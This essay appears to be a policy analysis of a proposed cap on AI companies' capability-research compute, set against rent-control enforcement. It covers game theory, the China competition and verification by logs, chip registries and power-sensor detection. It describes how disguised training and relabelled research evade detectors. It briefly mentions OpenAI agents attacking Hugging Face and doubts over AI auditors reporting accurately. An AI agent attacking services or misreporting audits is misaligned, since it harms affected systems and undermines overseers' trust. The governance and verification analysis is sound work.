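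The companies can't easily reach such a deal privately, because competition law restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products. Amodei says some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and will need government support. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. Altman has said OpenAI doesn't need to wait for an exemption before working on safety. A cap set by law would avoid the problem, because the companies would not need to agree on anything among themselves.

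However, none of these statements supports a compute cap. The July letter asks for tools that would make a slowdown possible, and OpenAI wants to measure capability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on the same day as OpenAI's essay, Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He wants the law to impose a deployment lag, which he calls a waiting period, of 60 to 90 days on much more capable new models.

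Anthropic has adopted a shorter wait of 14 days on its own, and will delay the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates what these steps would achieve. Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, compares them by how much they delay two milestones, AI that fully automates AI research and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work:

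| Step | Delay to automated AI research | Delay to automated white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60–90 day wait, required by law | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months |
| 14-day wait, if kept up throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

He expects the six-week delay in pre-training to put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research would continue. These are median results with wide uncertainty, and he thinks his model slightly underestimates the effect. They suggest that Anthropic will give up a few weeks on its own and would accept a few months if the law bound its rivals too. Larsen and Dean's 15% cap would set developers back about a year, and no leading developer has offered anything close to that.

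### The reward for cheating once others comply

A company that sincerely wants a cap on everyone may still want to break it. The usual model for this is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by cheating whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither cheated. The payoffs here are invented, in billions of dollars a year, for two developers under a cap that nobody enforces:

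| | B complies | B evades |
|---|---|---|
| **A complies** | A gets 10, B gets 10 | A gets 0, B gets 15 |
| **A evades** | A gets 15, B gets 0 | A gets 4, B gets 4 |

Evading raises A's payoff from 10 to 15 if B complies, and from 0 to 4 if B evades. B faces the same choice, so both evade and get 4 each. Both would have voted for the cap, since they would each get 10 if both complied.

The gain from evading is larger when the other company complies (5 against 4), so the temptation to evade grows as the cap begins to work. By contrast, a landlord's $300 in cash is worth about the same whether or not other landlords on the street are breaking the law.

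Under Becker's condition, the government could change the outcome by raising the expected penalty for evasion. If that penalty were $6 billion, A would do better to comply whatever B did. If B complied, A would get $9 billion by evading and $10 billion by complying. If B evaded, A would lose $2 billion by evading and break even by complying. Constantin notes that OpenAI's essay names nobody to check whether companies follow the rules and no consequence for breaking them, so the expected penalty would be zero.

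Companies that deal with each other for years can sometimes enforce an agreement themselves. Suppose that if one cheats, the other finds out after a year and both evade from then on. The cheat gains 5 in the first year and loses 6 in every later one. It then loses overall if it values each year at more than about 45% of the year before. But a company that expected a year's secret research to settle the contest would care little about what its rivals did afterwards.

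The dilemma may also overstate the conflict, because it leaves out the danger that evasion poses to the company doing it. Suppose any evasion creates a risk of catastrophe that each company counts as a loss of 6. A company that evades alone now gets 9, so it prefers to comply if it trusts its rival to do the same. If it expects its rival to evade, it still does better by evading too (−2 against −6). Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if none of them leaves to chase a hare. Each company then mainly needs assurance that the other will comply.

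John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, seems to have had something similar in mind when he wrote that he signed the July letter because it helps to establish "common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in his comment that no one was willing to stop alone, which fits either game. A regulator can't tell from such comments which game the companies are playing, and the executives may disagree about it among themselves. The regulator would be safer setting penalties as if the companies were in a prisoner's dilemma, since those penalties would do little harm in a stag hunt.

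### Investors and the White House

Investors give executives another reason to keep up with rivals. In September, Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public, though OpenAI said it would not do so in 2026 while it worked on safety. Karpf (2026) argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that companies racing for market share and investors' money can't police themselves. He added in a newsletter post, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's share offering. Amodei had compared his embedded evaluators to supervisors who work inside banks, and Karpf replied that bank supervisors matter only because the government can impose serious penalties.

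The first evidence from the stock market is milder than this argument suggests. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day it announced its waiting period, according to a Reuters report cited in Parekh's (2026) newsletter post on Amodei's "Pacing 2.0". The week before, they had fallen below their offer price of $83. One morning's trading is weak evidence, and investors may have judged, as Lifland did, that the immediate steps would delay the company by only days or weeks. They might react differently to a cap that removed three-quarters of its research compute.

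A cap also needs a government willing to enforce it. President Trump responded to the September statements by saying that "very negative forces" were raising exaggerated concerns, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. *Antitrust and AI's Threat to Humanity* (2026), a post on the antitrust newsletter The Monopoly Problem, attributes his opposition to a fear of losing ground to China. The post also notes that Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission who is not a Trump ally, thinks existing law can deal with dangerous AI products, but such enforcement would come only after the harm.

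The White House has since shifted its position slightly. Amodei writes that its Accord on Super Intelligence recommends steps similar to his embedded evaluators, and that it has set up a hotline with China to report incidents, but neither limits research. Even if Congress passed a cap, an administration that disliked it could underfund the auditors or settle cases for small fines, and companies would then expect a lower penalty.

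### Competition with China

An American compute cap would leave Chinese developers free to continue, which gives American companies an argument against the cap and perhaps an excuse for breaking it.

Parrack, whose October analysis for Forethought put American AI compute at about nine times China's, argues that the country can afford to slow down. He thinks its real advantage is this lead in compute, worth several years, and that its lead of a few months in research matters less. He estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times as much compute as its Chinese counterpart and could therefore do research about 1.9 times as fast. (The square root of 3.5 is about 1.9, so this matches the exponent of ½ in Gan's formula.)

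Parrack also doubts that racing is as fast as it looks. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release had already set OpenAI back by weeks or months, and a steadier pace might have avoided some of those delays. A lead is also worth little if China can steal it overnight, and a slower pace would give companies time to improve their security. The AI Futures Project adds that domestic limits would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to imitate and less advanced algorithms to steal.

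Whether the United States could keep its lead under a cap depends on how strict the cap is. Suppose an American and a Chinese company both put 64% of their compute into research, as in Larsen and Dean's example. With 3.5 times as much compute, the American company could cut its share to about 18% and still match its rival's research compute. Under a 15% cap, it would have about 82% as much research compute as its rival and work about 9% more slowly. At that rate, a lead of four months would last about three and a half years.

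Parrack considers the objection that China might pool its compute while American companies could not. By the same arithmetic, if five equal American companies shared all the country's compute under a 15% cap, each would have only 42% as much research compute as a single Chinese project that put in 64% of China's total. Each would work at about 65% of the Chinese project's speed, and the four-month lead would be gone in about 11 months. These figures are only a rough guide, since they assume that the ratio of compute stays the same and that nothing leaks. They suggest that a strict national cap would suit a delay of about a year better than a long one.

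Lifland expects that making superintelligent AI safe would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead, so he wants the United States to pause and then negotiate an international slowdown. Amodei is more optimistic about what the extra time from a domestic slowdown could achieve, and he insists that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Still, he wrote in September that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up little strategic advantage. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that the American lead leaves room for reasonable precautions and points out that the United States has other ways to restrain China.

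If officials come to think that a capped company is losing to China, they may decide not to inspect its logs too closely, even if they are wrong about China.

### Who would defend a compute cap?

Rent laws usually change after they pass. California's Costa-Hawkins Act of 1995, which landlords' groups supported, left local rent control in place but took away much of its effect. It let landlords in cities such as Berkeley and Santa Monica set a new rent when a tenant moved out, and it exempted single-family houses and new buildings. In 2018, 2020 and 2024, California voters rejected measures by tenants' groups to repeal or loosen the act. Opponents of the 2018 measure, mainly property owners, spent more than twice as much as its supporters.

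Tenants have also won. New York's legislature had weakened rent stabilisation in the 1990s, but in 2019 it closed the main routes for taking apartments out of the system, after an election gave Democrats control of both chambers and tenants' groups pressed them to act. Tenants have good reason to go to meetings, because they know roughly what they would lose without the law and have neighbours in the same position. A tenant who saves $600 a month, for example, would lose $7,200 a year.

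A compute cap would have nobody like her. The developer in the table could spend $100 million a year lobbying to remove the cap, which would be less than 2% of what it stood to gain. The cap's supporters would be defending a reduction in risk that they couldn't see. If the cap worked, the harm it was meant to prevent wouldn't happen, and its opponents could say it had never been needed.

Some groups might still defend a share cap. Customers would get more compute under one, though many would want better models sooner. The employees who signed the July letter know the work and would be costly to replace, but they tend to own stock in their companies. Companies might defend a cap for as long as they thought it was holding back their rivals.

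Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, gives the industry a further reason to accept a moderate limit. He expects politicians to slow AI down eventually, whether or not anyone has prepared a good method. Without one, he thinks they would use blunt measures, such as shutting down a laboratory or two, and the industry's worst case would be something close to nationalisation. A moderate limit might prevent these outcomes. He also doubts that politicians still regard competition with China as a sufficient reason to do nothing.

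Leicht distinguishes limits on inputs such as compute, safety tests that a company must pass before continuing, and limits on how much progress is allowed at a time. He would use all three in sequence. Input limits are popular because they are easy to measure and agree to. Mark Zuckerberg, for example, has suggested that Meta might move compute from research to inference. Leicht notes that a cynic would say Meta would give up less than its rivals by doing this, because it is better at deploying mediocre products than at making breakthroughs. David Sacks, an investor who has advised Trump on AI, has also favoured spending more compute on products and less on AI that improves itself.

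This support could disappear once there is a specific bill. Leicht says that nobody yet knows what "pacing" means in practice, so supporters can claim benefits that no rule would deliver, while opponents attack rules that no one has proposed. A share cap would force companies to take sides, because it would burden a research laboratory much more than a company that mostly serves customers. Leicht also thinks input limits are fairly easy to game.

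Costa-Hawkins gave landlords much of what they wanted through exemptions and a new rule for vacant flats, without abolishing rent control. After a compute cap had passed, AI companies could likewise leave the 15% figure alone and lobby for a narrower definition of capability research. If the new definition left out a quarter of the work that a strict auditor would have counted, the cap would in effect rise to 20%, and few voters would notice.

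## Is compute use easier to check than rent?

A tenant knows what rent she pays, and in many cities she can look up the legal maximum. Rent laws therefore leave much of the enforcement to her. If she complains, a court or rent board compares the two figures. It can then order the landlord to lower the rent and refund the difference. Some places also keep a register of legal rents, and a few employ auditors who look for overcharging without waiting for a complaint.

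Landlords often seem to break rent limits even when both the rent and the limit are public. Since July 2019, Paris has limited most new rents to 20% above a reference level for similar flats in the neighbourhood. An online map shows the limits, and since 2022 adverts have had to state them. The housing charity Fondation Abbé Pierre compared thousands of Paris adverts with the limits and found that 35% were too high in 2021 and 28% in 2023. Some of those rents may have been legal, because landlords can charge a supplement for an unusual feature such as a large terrace. The rent in the signed lease may also have differed from the advertised one.

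Apur, Paris's planning agency, has estimated that the limits still kept the city's rents about 5% lower than they would otherwise have been.

### Complaints, registers and audits

A tenant who knows that her rent is illegal may still not complain. If she objects before signing, the landlord can pick another applicant, and if she objects afterwards, she starts a quarrel with the person she relies on for repairs. A tenant may also be unsure what the limit is. In Germany, new rents in tight markets may be at most 10% above the local level for a comparable flat. That level depends on the building's age, location and fittings, so landlord and tenant can easily disagree about it.

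German law also did little to deter landlords at first. Until 2020, a tenant could recover only the excess rent due after she complained. A landlord who overcharged by €200 a month for two years before the complaint kept €4,800 even if he lost the case. Since then, a tenant who complains within 30 months of moving in can recover all the excess rent, but the landlord still repays only that excess. In 2025 Berlin opened an office that checks rents for free, and in its first months it found that nearly all the rents tenants brought to it were too high. Tenants who suspect overcharging are the most likely to come, so this doesn't show how common it is across the city.

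New York has had some success enforcing its rent rules without relying on complaints. In 2012 the state set up a unit to audit landlords, and by 2018 it had brought more than 70,000 apartments back onto the rent register, mainly by pursuing owners who had stopped filing. The unit could do this because the state already knew which buildings should have been on the register.

### Counting and locating chips

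A compute regulator would have no equivalent of the tenant to start from, but it would have a better version of New York's register. Each chip can do only a certain amount of work in a day, so a company's log of its computing jobs has to add up to the number of chips it owns multiplied by the hours in the period. Rent has no such total to check against, so a secret payment of $300 leaves no gap in anyone's accounts except perhaps the tenant's.

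Suppose a company has a million H100s, which provide 336 million chip-hours in two weeks. If the log accounts for 330 million, including idle time, 6 million are left unexplained, or 1.8% of the total. That gap hardly matters under a 15% share cap. But at 40% of top speed, 6 million chip-hours come to about 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP, more than eight times the ceiling in MIRI's draft treaty. So records that are accurate enough to enforce a share cap may be much too rough to enforce a low FLOP ceiling at the same company.

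Chips should be fairly easy to count. Ansari notes that fewer than two dozen factories made advanced chips as of 2023, so a registry could follow each chip from the factory to the data centre and then to the scrapyard. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists measurability and concentration in a few companies among the properties that make compute suitable for verification.

A regulator can also check where a registered chip is. A trusted server sends the chip a coded question and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so if the reply comes back within a millisecond, the chip is within 150 kilometres of the server. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. One million dollars is the price of about 30 H100s.

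The concentration of compute may matter less than it used to. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong post, quotes Anthropic as stating that its frontier models mostly took no more than 10^26 FLOP, and often considerably less. At 40% of top speed, 30,000 H100s could perform 10^26 FLOP in a little over three months. A reply to the post notes that Anthropic's statement covered most of the models it released this year, so its strongest ones may have used more. If capable models need only a modest cluster, a regulator enforcing a ceiling would have to watch many more owners. A share cap on the leading companies would be less affected, because it limits how they divide a very large total.

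### From log to audit

The count shows how much computing a company could have done. Larsen and Dean propose the verified compute allocation disclosure to find out what the chips did. The company first logs every job, recording the chip-hours, the type of chip, when the job ran and who started it. For research jobs, the log also points to the code and data, and to any AI agent that launched the job. For customer jobs, it gives the model, the number of tokens and whether the results were later used in training. It also includes a transcript, unless the customer's contract says the company keeps no data.

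The company next converts the hours into a common unit, such as H100-hours, so that an hour on a chip twice as fast as an H100 counts as two. Software and staff then sort the jobs by purpose. An AI agent writing code for a new training method would count as capability research, even though the chips are only running inference.

The company then publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks. It explains its method, estimates its error rate and lists any discrepancies that the auditor couldn't resolve. It also describes a random sample, weighted by compute use, of perhaps 30 research projects that it did not count as capability work.

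That last step can work even with a small sample. If a tenth of the compute in the exempt research category went to capability work, a sample of 30 would include at least one such project 96% of the time (1 − 0.9^30). If only a hundredth did, a single sample would include one 26% of the time, but 26 fresh samples over a year would almost certainly include at least one. But somebody still has to recognise the project as capability work from a short description, and the sample doesn't cover jobs filed as work for customers.

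Finally, an outside auditor checks the disclosure. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026), the auditor confirms that the compute it can see was used as the company says, and makes sure there is no compute it can't see. Most alternatives to a cap would need the same checks. For instance, a waiting period before companies use new models for their own research works only if someone can tell which models are running on which chips.

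Larsen and Dean want companies to publish their compute figures in documents where a false statement can have consequences. They would start with the safety frameworks that California already requires, and move to financial disclosures or a dedicated law as soon as possible. Executives who could face liability would then have a reason to check their staff's work. This matters because the head of an AI company might publish a false figure in good faith after someone lower down misfiled a project, whereas a landlord knows what rent he charges.

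Larsen and Dean judge this basic version too weak to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would put companies under strong pressure to cheat. They worry most about research done on compute outside the company and capability work labeled as something else, partly because both can happen without anyone lying.

### What a 6% error would mean

They argue that additional measures could keep the error to about 6% even under that pressure, but they don't specify in their summary what the 6% is a share of. If it is a share of the capability research that a company reports, a company that reports using 15% of its compute for this research might really be using 15.9%. If it is a share of all the company's compute, the true figure might be 21%. The second reading seems more likely, since the disclosure expresses everything as a share of the total.

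Gan's model of research speed, with the same assumptions as before, gives the effect on a 15% cap:

| Meaning of the 6% | True share for research | Extra research speed | Delay from the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No error | 15% | None | 9 months |
| 6% of reported research | 15.9% | 3% | 8.7 months |
| 6% of all compute | 21% | 18% | 6.8 months |

On the less favourable reading, a company could do 40% more capability research than the cap allows, but about three-quarters of the delay would remain. A stricter cap would lose a larger share of the delay. Under a 5% cap, the same error would let a company more than double its research, and the delay would fall from about 17 months to 11.

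A regulator could allow for the error by capping the reported share at 9%, which would keep the true share at or below 15%. But because some companies might lie, honest ones would lose two-fifths of their research allowance.

The undetected part of the extra compute is also the most profitable per unit. In the running example, the first six hidden units would bring in about $17 million a year. That is nearly a quarter of the gain from evading the cap completely, with an eighth of the extra compute.

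Six per cent is meant as an upper limit on the error when a company is determined to cheat, so the error for an ordinary company could be much smaller. The figure is a theoretical estimate, and nobody has yet tested the system against such cheating. The closest measured figure for housing is the share of Paris adverts above the rent limit, but the two can't be compared directly because the Paris figure measures how many landlords break the rule, not by how much.

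### Telling training from other work

The company supplies the log, so an auditor would want some evidence from another source. Chips produce a lot of it. For example, training runs in cycles, each ending with an update to the parameters, and the power a chip draws shows this pattern. In 2026, three groups of researchers tested whether software could recognise these cycles.

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) uses measurements that Nvidia chips already take, such as temperature, power and memory use. Rahman and Tajdari collected these once a second during 1,404 runs on nine chip models, from a laptop chip to the latest data-centre chips. The measurements don't reveal a company's data or the contents of its models. But they pass through software that the chip's owner controls, so the results hold only if the hardware protects the readings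 from tampering.

An outside sensor avoids that problem. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cable of one H200 GPU and recorded 930 five-second samples of ordinary work and 680 of disguised training. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used a similar probe on an H200 from the same hosting company, but trained his software only on permitted work and had it flag anything else.

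| | Rahman and Tajdari | Gargiulo and Kulp | Kimpson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Nine models, up to eight chips at once | One chip | One chip |
| Accuracy overall | 98.2% | 97% on ordinary work | One false alarm in 8.8 hours |
| Disguised training detected | 43–87% in the hardest unfamiliar cases | At least 99% for three disguises, 48–88% for a fourth | At least 99.9% |
| Depends on | Readings that nobody can forge | Physical access to the chip | Honest recordings of permitted work |

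An extra rule raised Gargiulo and Kulp's weakest result to at least 98%. Rahman and Tajdari detected at least 99.6% of disguised training that ran on several chips, which is encouraging because large models need many chips. Their detector also supports the method for finding runs split between cloud providers, because that method works only if each provider can recognise training on its own machines.

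These are good results for a first year of work, but they come from small set-ups. Kimpson's model had 168 million parameters, less than a two-thousandth the size of the largest Llama 3.1, and he didn't test the detector against an operator who adapts to it. If the recordings of permitted work are wrong, his monitor can stop detecting training without any sign that it has failed. Testing the monitor on known training runs exposes some of these failures but not all.

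If 100,000 chips each raised a false alarm every 8.8 hours, inspectors would also get more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. They would have to look for patterns across many chips instead of checking each alarm, and none of the three studies tested this approach at the scale of a real data centre.

A detector can be useful even if it misses some training runs, because disguising a run slows it down. The four disguises that Gargiulo and Kulp tried cut training speed by 28–69%. In the running example, secretly moving a unit of compute from customers to research produces $5 million of value and loses $2 million of revenue, for a net gain of $3 million. If hiding it slows the research by 28%, the value drops to $3.6 million and the net gain to $1.6 million. If the slowdown exceeds 60%, the company would do better to serve the customers.

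A share cap requires more of a detector than a ban on training does, because the regulator has to measure how much training is happening, not just whether any is. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, calls checking a cap arguably more demanding, though a cap would let some training continue.

Disguised training is a bigger obstacle for a regulator than random detection errors. Rahman and Tajdari's detector recognises 98.9% of training and wrongly flags 3.1% of other work. If a company used 15% of its compute for training, the detector would flag 17.4%, and a regulator who knew the error rates could work back to 15%. But if the company also used 6% for disguised training and the detector caught only 43% of that, the same correction would give 17.5% when the true figure was 21%.

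Capability research involves a good deal of inference as well as training. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a proposal for checking international agreements, says that verifying only the split between training and inference would probably not be enough to rule out secret development.

### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is also making the physical difference between training and inference less useful for checking compute use. Most of the method's running time goes on generating attempts at tasks, according to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to it. Larsen and Dean would count these attempts towards the cap, but their power sensor readings could look much like those from answering customers.

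Suppose, with invented figures, that a company uses 15% of its compute for capability research, and that attempts at tasks make up 8 of those 15 percentage points. A sensor that detected only parameter updates would measure the share as 7% or less, so the company could more than double its research before the sensor showed 15%.

Companies have ordinary reasons to mix training with serving customers. *ROSE* (2026), an engineering paper, describes a way to generate attempts, when many are needed, on chips that normally serve customers. It notes that the teams running the two systems often use the same inference software. Ansari also expects that training and inference may become harder to tell apart.

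*Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) lists several ways that running training attempts still differs from serving customers. Customers send requests whenever they like, while a training system launches attempts in planned batches. Training also repeats the same tasks, and the model changes between rounds. An auditor with the company's logs could look for these patterns. A power probe might also detect some of them, but Gargiulo and Kulp's training samples were all fine-tuning, so their 97% result doesn't show how well it would do.

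An inspector who doubts that a let in Catalonia is seasonal has an easier job than one checking compute use, because he can ask the tenant why she lives there.

### Inspectors and whistleblowers

Inspectors can also visit data centres to count chips, compare serial numbers with a registry and check that the machines match the log. Ansari rates inspections as ready to use now, although they take a lot of labour and show only what is there on the day. A site drawing 100 megawatts can't be disguised as a warehouse, and inspecting a dozen large companies is more feasible than inspecting a city's landlords ever was.

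Finding out what the chips are computing takes much deeper access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of AI companies, sets out four levels of assurance. The highest includes short-notice inspections, hardware tests and continuous monitoring designed to catch active deception. As Ansari notes, the proposal treats that level as not yet technically or organisationally feasible.

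Even an accurate log can be too long for anyone to read. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the evaluation group METR investigated about 1,300 transcripts, some of them millions of tokens long, along with 1.2 million fragments of files. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) reports that METR had to use AI to read this material and spent roughly $400,000 on it. The investigators still had doubts about whether their AI had reported everything accurately. That investigation covered a single incident, whereas an auditor under a cap would receive an entire company's records every two weeks, though it could check samples instead of reading everything.

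Secrecy makes compute use harder to check. A tenant can show her lease to anyone, but a company's training code may be worth billions to a rival or a foreign government. Any auditor with access to the code could leak it, so companies have a legitimate reason to show as little as they can.

Employees already have access to the company's computing systems. If a company with a million chips secretly moved 6% of them into research, 60,000 chips would be doing work that didn't match the log, and a fair number of engineers would probably notice. But each might see only a small part of that work, and as companies hand more research to AI agents, fewer people may know what a given job is for.

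California's SB 53 protects some of these employees. It bars AI companies from retaliating against staff who report violations of the act, and it requires large developers to provide an anonymous reporting channel. But the protection covers only people whose job is to assess or manage serious safety risks, so it may not cover the engineer who schedules the training runs.

Larsen and Dean suggest putting compute figures into financial disclosures. They don't mention that this could give employees a large financial incentive to expose breaches of a compute cap, like the one overcharged tenants in New York have when they can claim triple damages. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays informants 10–30% of what it collects when penalties exceed $1 million. If a false compute figure misled investors and brought a penalty of $500 million, the employee who reported it could receive between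 $50 million and $150 million. This would work only for companies that sell securities, and only if the false figure mattered to investors.

### What a cap could use today

Ansari's review sorts 20 hardware-based mechanisms by how close they are to use. The ones that bear most directly on a compute cap are these:

| Check | Readiness in April 2026 | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud providers' billing records | Usable now | Leave out chips that a company owns |
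| Inspections of data centres | Usable now | Can't be continuous |
| Metering a site's electricity | Usable now as a rough guide | Can't tell training from other heavy computing |
| Software that recognises training | Usable now if the operator cooperates | Weaker against deliberate disguise |
| Chip registry | Near term | Needs to include chips already sold |
| Location checks by response time | Near term | Show where a chip is, not what it does |
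| Counting operations on the chip | Needs research | No working prototype |
| Cryptographic proof of what a run did | Needs research | Methods still at an early stage |

When Ansari wrote, nobody had systematically tested whether software could recognise disguised training. The three studies above have since begun to do so, but two of them used a single chip.

The most useful device for a FLOP ceiling would be a tamper-resistant counter on the chip. H100s already have counters, but Nvidia designed them for finding faults, and the chips' owners can access them through the chip's software. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop a secure version and another four years for enough chips to have it. Counting from April 2026, enough chips would have it in late 2031 at the earliest. Ansari suggests aiming for hardware that shows when someone has tampered with it, since no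 chip can be made completely tamper-proof. Nuclear inspectors work to a similar standard.

*Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey by a self-described non-expert, concludes that the technical tools aren't ready to deploy. A treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. The data centres could be turned back on once better tools were available. It is easy to check that a data centre is idle, because its electricity use falls sharply. Checking that a busy one spends 15% of its time on research rather than 21% requires a much more precise measurement.

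To enforce a share cap from January 2027, the date Larsen and Dean use, a regulator would therefore have to rely on company logs, billing records, inspections and employees willing to talk. That is more evidence than most rent boards have, and it may be enough to check the total amount of compute. To check the research share, the regulator would still depend heavily on how the company had labelled its own work. The regulator could require only disclosure at first and add the cap later, which would let auditors find honest mistakes first, but companies have much less reason to falsify a figure before it is subject to a cap.
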